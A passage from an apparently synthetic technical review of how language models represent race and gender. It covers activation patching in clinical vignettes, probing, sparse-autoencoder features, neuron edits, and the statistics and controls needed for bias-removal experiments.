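Suppose a model has two mechanisms. One links the word "black" to weapons and adds 3 to the score of a biased answer. The other subtracts 3 whenever the hidden state indicates that the text is about race. They cancel, so the output is fair. Projecting out the race direction disables the second mechanism but not the first, which doesn't depend on that direction, so the output becomes biased.

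The same could happen in lending if a model had learned to offset a proxy such as a county or a university. Removing the race direction works when that direction drives the unequal decision, as it probably did in the résumé audit, where midpoint editing nearly closed the racial gap. Removal can do harm when the direction mainly triggers a correction. Sun and colleagues didn't project out race, so they give a reason to expect this harm but don't demonstrate it directly.

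Different inputs can explain why Sun and colleagues report that aligned models can fail to represent race, while Tripathy and Buckmann report that an aligned model retains it up to the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann used names, the inputs for which Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model represents race clearly. Tripathy and Buckmann also didn't compare Gemma-3's hidden states with those of its base version, so they can't say whether alignment strengthened or weakened the race difference.

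The two papers disagree about the role of the retained information. Tripathy and Buckmann treat it mainly as a weakness that someone could exploit, though they leave open whether removing it would be wise. Sun and colleagues see it as part of what keeps answers fair. Both could be right about the same model, since a signal that triggers a correction at its natural strength might still cause denials at 40 times that strength.

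To help decide between them, one could project the race direction out of Gemma-3, or move it to the midpoint, and rerun the 1,500 pairs. If approvals stayed equal, the model was probably not using that direction to keep them equal. If a gap opened, the model was using it, and removing the direction would have made a fair model unfair.

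## Patient gender and race in clinical text

Hospitals have begun to use language models to summarise records and support decisions, so errors about a patient's gender or race can affect care. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for both attributes in the same models with the same method. They concluded that gender is concentrated in one place and race is more spread out, though their evidence is better for gender than for race.

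### Changing the patient's gender with one vector

When asked to write vignettes (short invented case descriptions), OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female. The real shares in the United States are about 64% and 76%.

To find where the model holds gender, the team used activation patching, which copies part of the computation from one prompt into another, much as Vig and colleagues had done with GPT-2. They took one feed-forward layer's output at "Male" in "The patient is Male" and put it in place of the same layer's output at one token of the vignette prompt. They tried each layer and token in turn and scored the result as

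(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the patch. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.55, for example, scores 0.5.

The scores were highest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease name. Patching only that place, with the patch scaled by a factor of two or more, made every vignette about a man and hardly changed perplexity. The table shows the share of male patients in multiple sclerosis vignettes generated by three other models.

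| Model | Layer patched (total) | Before | After | After, patch scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 (32) | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 16 (42) | 2% | 83% | 85% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 39 (64) | 10% | 96% | 96% |

One layer was enough in every model, but the depth of that layer varied between models. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that gender is localised in intermediate layers, but layer 5 of Llama doesn't fit that description.

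The patch also worked when it came from a prompt about a disease. The activation for "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer and scaled up, made all the sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patients male. In sentences about nurses, secretaries and teachers, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. This suggests that anatomical facts and job stereotypes act through a shared gender signal, much as *GKnow* found with pronouns.

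These results show that later layers respond to a strong male signal at this site, but not that the model's own preference for female patients comes from there. To test that, one could replace the activation with its average over many diseases and see whether the share of women falls towards the real figure. The patch overwrites thousands of numbers, so it doesn't show how many directions are needed to represent gender. Switching the patients from almost all women to all men also doesn't make the model fairer.

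### Is race really more spread out?

In clinical text generated by OLMo-7B, 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 38% of real American patients, and 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 21%. Patching at either layer 4 or around layer 19 changed the patient's race. Single-layer patches generally had less effect than they had for gender, so the team also patched up to 11 neighbouring layers at once. This worked better, which they took as a sign that race is more dispersed than gender in the model.

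Their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the share of vignettes with the intended race after the patch, averaged over the three races tried for each disease.

| Disease and central layer | One layer | One layer, patch doubled | Up to 11 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, layer 4 | 61% | 78% | 77% |
| Hepatitis B, layer 19 | 12% | 20% | 55% |
| Sarcoidosis, layer 4 | 76% | 76% | 74% |
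| Sarcoidosis, layer 19 | 43% | 52% | 80% |

Patching more layers helped a lot around layer 19, but a single doubled patch did just as well at layer 4. The effect also depended on the target race. An unscaled patch at layer 4 made 98% of hepatitis B patients Hispanic when that was the target, but only 13% white when white was the target. Patching more layers sometimes weakened the effect. The share of Black patients fell from 72% with one layer patched to 8% with three, which is hard to explain if race is simply spread over neighbouring layers.

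Gemma-2 9B and OLMo-2 32B fit the team's conclusion better. Single-layer patches produced the intended race in 6% to 26% of vignettes, while patches over several layers did so in 76% to 91%. Scaling up the single-layer patch made no difference, but this is probably an artefact. Both models normalise each feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, so if the team edited the output before that step, the normalisation would have cancelled the scaling. This would also explain why scaling hardly mattered for gender in these two models. In Llama, which has no such step, scaling raised the share of vignettes with the intended race from 16% to 66%.

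As with the features in the mortgage model, race could be spread over many layers and still need few dimensions.

### Depression risk and diagnosis

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether patched demographics affect clinical predictions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and, for the gender test, replaced the gendered words with neutral ones. They asked OLMo-7B whether each patient was at risk of depression, while patching the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the one for "Male", "Female", "White" or "Black".

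The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black than for white patients. The racial gap varied widely between four wordings of the question. When the text stated the patient's race instead, the gap was only 4.3 points, so the patch may exaggerate the effect.

The team also had the model rank possible diagnoses. The average rank of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between men and women and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and each came from a single case.

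### Pushing race neurons down

Hu and colleagues looked for individual neurons that encode race in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens. On real clinical notes, the probes distinguished White, Black and Asian patients with 90% to 94% accuracy when the note stated the patient's race. When the note gave only a clue, such as the need for an interpreter, accuracy was 76% to 82%.

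Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. The team ranked the neurons in the last four layers by the cosine between their output vectors and the probe's direction for a group. From the top 20, they kept those whose vectors raised the scores of words clearly linked to the group, including names of groups, countries and languages, and some racist terms.

Hu and colleagues conclude that race is distributed over many units. A representation spread over many units could still occupy only a few dimensions, and the probes used only one direction per group.

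To test whether the neurons cause errors, the team asked the models to infer a patient's race from indirect clues. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian, perhaps because many of them spoke Russian and Russia lies partly in Asia. Qwen made 36 errors in total and Mistral made 21. The team then made the activations of the neurons for each model's wrongly favoured group strongly negative, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5.

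Editing the neurons found from explicit mentions of race eliminated each model's most common wrong answer. The new answers were correct in all of Qwen's cases, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Editing the neurons found from indirect clues left some of the original error. Stronger edits damaged the output, and at a factor of 20, Qwen gave no valid answer 63% of the time.

However, the reported results cover only patients whom the models had misclassified. The neurons raise the scores of words such as "Asian", so lowering their activations makes that answer less likely for everyone, probably including patients who are Asian.

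In Llama, these neurons already had an average activation of −0.59 when the model called a White patient Asian, so on average they were already counteracting the error. The edit made them at least five times as negative, which steers the model away from a word without removing the cause of the mistake. Hu and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control the bias, and they didn't test diagnoses or treatments.

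### One race feature, simple and realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models. The mortgage study had found no clear race feature with sparse autoencoders, but Ahsan and Wallace searched for the features that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. The top feature in each model responded to "African-American" and to cocaine use, and the one in the smaller model also responded to incarceration and gunshot wounds.

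When the models were asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, turning this feature up raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Turning up features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

This may partly reflect a stereotype about Black patients, but the feature responds to gunshot wounds as well as race, so amplifying it may also add the idea of violence directly.

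Next, they set the feature to zero and had the models write vignettes. The table gives the share of Black patients in these vignettes and compares the edit with an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Before | Instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

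The edit had much less effect in realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each hospital note, one describing the patient as African-American and one as white, and asked the models about the patient's risk of a condition. They also used cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. The models' score for "yes" minus their score for "no" differed by race in all five comparisons, though in one the 2B model favoured Black patients for pain medication.

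Setting seven race features to zero in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model left three of the five gaps unchanged. The gap for fibroids fell only from 0.51 to 0.46, and the gap for gestational hypertension from 0.18 to 0.15. Editing five layers instead of one did not noticeably strengthen the effect on the scores. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced four of the gaps but overcorrected the fifth.

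Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in complex tasks. The difference between the vignettes and the realistic tasks may also come from what they measure. In a vignette, the model writes the patient's race, so a feature for "African-American" affects whether it writes those words. In the realistic tasks, the text already states the race, and the output is a medical judgement that race can influence in other ways. The gender patches and the race neurons also had their largest effects on words that name the attribute.

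### When sex and ancestry matter

A clinical model sometimes needs information about a patient's gender or race. It should consider pregnancy only in patients who could be pregnant, and sickle cell disease is more common in people with ancestors from certain regions. But models also learn false claims about race. *Same child, different risk* cites an experiment in which four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims.

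Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, describe the cost of removing all demographic information. Suppose that a disease affects a share π₁ of one group and π₂ of another. If a model's internal representation holds no information about group, the model must flag the same share q of both. Its error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share who are ill, so

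e₁ + e₂ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

For example, if 10% of one group and 2% of the other are ill and the model flags 2% of each, it misses at least eight in ten cases in the first group. (Linear erasure at one layer is a weaker edit and need not force equal rates.)

The tests used tables of data and chest X-rays, not language models. On one of the tables, removing group information lowered the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.90 to 0.71. It also widened the gap in error rates between the groups from 0.05 to 0.31.

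Removing only the differences between people with the same outcome worked much better, with figures of 89% and 0.03. The version of LEACE that He and colleagues proposed does this for linear information. In medicine, however, if a disease tends to be more severe in one group, making all the ill patients look alike hides that difference.

Whether a racial gap counts as bias also depends on what the model is asked. Fibroids, which are more common in Black women, produced the largest gap in Ahsan and Wallace's tests. Ahsan and Wallace treat this gap as bias because they asked the model to judge from the individual patient's notes. If the model were instead asked how likely the disease was, and the notes held little evidence, some gap would be correct.

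*Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that models can recover a patient's race from clinical notes even after the words for race are deleted, and may still reproduce biased treatment decisions.

A selective edit would have to break the link between race and, say, pain relief, but keep the patient's sex, the diseases that depend on it and real differences in risk. It would also have to preserve clinical facts that share a feature with race, such as a patient's cocaine use.

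Testing such an edit would require two sets of matched pairs, one in which changing the patient's group should not change the answer and one in which it should. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a 16,000-question test of this kind for law, religion and other subjects. They found that existing debiasing methods can make models worse at recognising real differences, and that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks would not reveal this because a model could pass them by ignoring groups.

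None of the experiments on clinical language models included the second set of pairs. Some edits to pronoun predictions also damaged factual gender information, and a similar loss in a clinical model could cause it to omit pregnancy as a possible cause of a woman's abdominal pain.

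## Why the measurements disagree

Studies disagree about whether a demographic attribute takes up one, four or 500 dimensions of a model's vectors, and about whether bias in those vectors predicts bias in decisions. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the same words for different measurements.

### What the dimension counts count

| Study | Attribute and model | What the number counts | Number | Dimensions in the space |
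|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Gender, word2vec | Components that dominate the differences within matched pairs | 1 | 300 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Gender, BERT | Directions removed by repeated probing | 100 to 300 | 768 |
| Jahan | Gender, one attention head in BERT | Directions removed in the chosen edit | 4 | 64 |
| Nguyen and Tan | Race, Gemma 2B | Dimensions copied to transplant a decision | 500 | 2,048 |

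None of these numbers is a proven minimum. The single component in word2vec stands out from the rest but leaves about half of the variation among the pairs unexplained. Repeated probing removes far more directions than linear erasure needs, since one is enough to equalise two group means. Jahan chose four directions after trying one to eight, and Nguyen and Tan kept 500 dimensions because this gave the best debiasing.

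Some searches learn the size of the subspace instead of fixing it in advance. The search that Trinley and colleagues used for pronouns gives each coordinate of the rotated hidden state a weight between 0 (leave it unchanged) and 1 (copy it). The boundary between copied and unchanged coordinates starts out gradual and sharpens during training. The learned size can still be larger than necessary.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) report another kind of count, the intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points vary. It was between 4 and 7 in six models, whether the sentences signalled gender, race, religion or age. All four sets of sentences used the same professions, traits and activities, so this number may largely reflect the variety of the sentences rather than the number of dimensions needed to represent gender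 or race.

### Three counts from the same data

The procedures can give different results for the same hidden states. In an invented example, the states have three coordinates, and the difference between the two members of a matched pair is (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) or (1, −1, −1), each equally often.

Principal component analysis gives three components here. Each coordinate contributes equally to the squared differences and the cross terms cancel, so each component accounts for a third of the total.

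Repeated probing removes two directions. The second and third coordinates have the same average in both groups, so the group means differ only by (1, 0, 0). Suppose that within each group the first two coordinates have the variances and correlation of the earlier two-coordinate example, and the third is unrelated to them. Projecting out the first probe's weights again leaves 62% of the distance between the means, so a second round is needed. That round leaves only the third coordinate, which has the same average in both groups.

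If the model outputs "yes" whenever the first coordinate is above some threshold, transferring the decision from one member of a pair to the other takes one dimension, because copying that coordinate always transfers the decision.

The counts could fall in a different order with other data or another model. If every pair differed by exactly (1, 0, 0), principal component analysis would find one component, while repeated probing could still remove two. If the model output "yes" only when all three coordinates were above a threshold, a transplant could need all three dimensions. The components depend only on the differences within pairs. A probe's weights also depend on how the texts vary in other ways, and the number of dimensions a transplant needs depends on what the later layers do with the hidden state.

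### Why a perfect probe stops being perfect

A probe's score depends on the test texts as well as the model. Hai and Li trained linear probes on six models (the GPT-2 family, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B) for four attributes. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other (0.5 for guessing). On matched pairs that differed only in a cue such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute.

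They then mixed in sentences with no demographic cue and gave those sentences random group labels. With 300 sentences, 30% of which had a cue, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. For realistic text, the paper gives a wider range of 0.55 to 0.75. Its example for 0.55 is an audit of only 100 sentences with even fewer cues.

Hai and Li derive a formula for the best AUC that any probe could reach:

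AUC(max) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of texts with a cue. Among those texts, the separation s is the distance between the two groups' means, measured in standard deviations along the direction that best separates the groups. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Each term covers one possibility when we draw a text from each group. With probability α², both texts have a cue, and the separation is s. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one has a cue, and the separation is s/2 because the formula assumes that texts without a cue lie halfway between the groups. Otherwise, neither text has a cue, and the probe is right half the time. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of √2.

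With 30% of texts marked and perfect separation, both values of Φ are 1, so the ceiling is

0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7²/2 = 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755

No probe, linear or nonlinear, can score above this ceiling under the formula's assumptions, which include normally distributed hidden states. The measured scores were 0.03 to 0.08 below it, which Hai and Li attribute to training on few examples. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.015 across shares of marked text ranging from very low to 100%.

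The AUC therefore falls from 1.000 to about 0.7 in realistic text because most of the texts contain no information about the label, not because the models represent gender less clearly. A perfect AUC is also a poor measure of how strongly a model represents gender, because a separation of 4 already gives an AUC above 0.997. The measured separations ranged from about 8 to 40, so models with very different separations got the same score. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the template sentences, the separations fell by about half or more, but the AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

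These probes detect explicit cues, so the gender probes detect factual gender. To look for stereotypes, Hai and Li applied the gender probes to sentences about occupations with no gender cues. The probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The direction for factual gender thus seems to overlap with stereotyped gender, which fits the entanglement *GKnow* found in neurons. However, the test covered only 16 occupations, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the result considerably.

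### A null result can be an underpowered test

An AUC near 0.5 can mean that the model doesn't represent the attribute, or that the test was too small to detect it. With n held-out texts, half from each group, a useless probe has an average AUC of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n).

With 100 texts, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an AUC above roughly 0.595. If only 5% of the texts have a cue, the formula gives an AUC ceiling of 0.549, even with perfect separation. The test would miss the information about four times in five. Even with the best possible probe, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 870 texts. Hai and Li advise reporting a null result from too small a test as "underpowered", not as "unbiased".

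Statistical errors can also produce false positives. Using random data, Hai and Li split the same sample into training and test parts in five ways and treated the five results as independent. Their test gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Tests of decisions need the same care, because failing to find a significant gap doesn't establish that the gap is small. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight recent models identical applications under Chilean surnames that were either common or associated with the elite. The study set 0.10 standard deviations in advance as the largest effect it would treat as negligible, then used equivalence tests to check whether the data ruled out larger effects. The data did so for five models. The results for the other three were either too imprecise to rule out larger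 effects or borderline, although only one showed a nominally significant effect.

A claim that removing a direction changed nothing needs the same kind of margin. Without one, researchers could easily conclude from a small experiment that the model doesn't use a direction when it does.

### Bias in vectors and bias in behaviour

A simple model shows why a representation measure and a behavioural measure can come apart. Suppose that a decision depends on the score n·h, where h is the hidden state and n is a fixed vector. Projecting out a bias direction g changes the score to

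n·h′ = n·h − (h·g)(n·g)

The representation measure depends on h·g, but the effect on the decision also depends on n·g, the overlap between g and the direction that drives the decision. If two groups are 2 units apart along g and n·g is 0.8, g contributes 1.6 to the gap in their scores. If n·g is zero, g contributes nothing, and if n·g is negative, g favours the other group. Two models with the same bias in their vectors can therefore make quite different decisions.

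Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the relationship in hundreds of small systems built on static word embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving stereotyped word pairs closer together or further apart. They then compared WEAT scores with differences in precision and recall between groups in two applications, pronoun resolution and hate speech detection.

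"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no reliable correlation between bias measured in word embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. For pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderately positive with word2vec but absent with fastText, which builds word vectors from pieces of words. For English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in recall between groups was positive when the researchers edited the finished vectors and negative when they changed the training text. Spanish hate speech detection showed no consistent pattern.

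Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test the removal of a gender subspace because they expected it to improve WEAT scores without making applications fairer. Gonen and Goldberg had already found that it hardly changes a word's neighbours. The experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues undermine WEAT as a measure of progress, but they don't directly show how removing the subspace affects behaviour. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) later compared 19 contextual models and also found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between them.

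Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave the WinoBias sentences to four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model matched the occupation to a male pronoun than to a female one. They measured this twice, first using the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation, then using a multiple-choice prompt. The two results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlation for each demographic category ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

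Both of these scores are behavioural. The two findings can easily both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two outputs of the same model, using the same metric and largely the same sentences. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared distances between word vectors with the errors of a separately trained system.

The amount of bias can also change a lot when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under the multiple-choice prompt, although the correlation was 0.94.

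The older result means that a lower bias score on the vectors is no evidence of a fairer system. The newer result suggests that stereotyped completions are a useful warning of stereotyped answers in a similar task, but it provides no evidence about subspaces.

Even behavioural measures can disagree when their tasks differ more. In the Chilean surname study, seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities when forced to guess, but their decisions hardly favoured those names. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 percentage points, yet surnames had almost no effect on its decisions. Across models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, but with only eight models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also hard to detect when nearly all the decision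 effects are close to zero.

A more direct test of hidden states in current models gave more favourable results. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmful or harmless text, then blended the fine-tuned models to get seven versions of each, from safe to harmful. Because fine-tuning can shift the whole space of hidden states, they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 reference sentences instead of by its raw vector. They then measured how far sentences about each social group had moved towards positive or negative descriptions of people.

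This movement correlated with the change in biased or toxic output in 15 of 18 combinations of model family, benchmark and fine-tuning method. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84, and the weakest results came from Gemma.

The method could help flag a model that has become more biased. It doesn't show that the movement in hidden states causes the biased output, because harmful training text can change both. The blended versions also lie on a line from safe to harmful, so anything that changes steadily along that line would correlate with the output. Testing whether a subspace contributes to a decision requires editing the subspace and measuring the effect on the decision.

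### Controls for a removal experiment

An experiment that edits a bias subspace should also edit random subspaces of the same dimension, in the same way and at the same layers and tokens, for comparison. Nguyen and Tan compared their race averaging with projecting out random dimensions, which is a harsher edit. Averaging inside a random subspace would have been a fairer comparison.

When a study removes a single direction, a random direction is too weak a control, because it accounts for so little of a hidden state that removing it has almost no effect. A stricter control would be a direction for an unrelated attribute, such as verb tense, found by the same method and with similar variation along it.

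An edit should leave the overall acceptance rate about the same, because a model that rejects everyone, as Gemma did after some edits, also has no gap between groups. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 50% of an equally large one, an edit that brings both to 55% removes the gap without making the model stricter or more lenient. Some changes in the overall rate may be justified. Nguyen and Tan defend a 5-point rise in Gemma's admissions because the rates for Black and Latino applicants had to increase to match the others. The experiment should also check that better-qualified applicants still do better.

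Researchers should choose the direction, the layer and the strength of the edit on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. The new prompts should differ in wording, format and how they signal the group, because Nguyen and Tan's subspace failed when they turned sentences into a bulleted list. Holding out random examples from the same templates is a much weaker test, since a direction that depends on the template can still pass it.

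Finally, the edit should leave factual gender intact, so that a model still writes "she" after "sister" even when it no longer favours "she" after "nurse". The prompts in *GKnow*, which include 62 adjectives coded as feminine or masculine, can test both behaviours.
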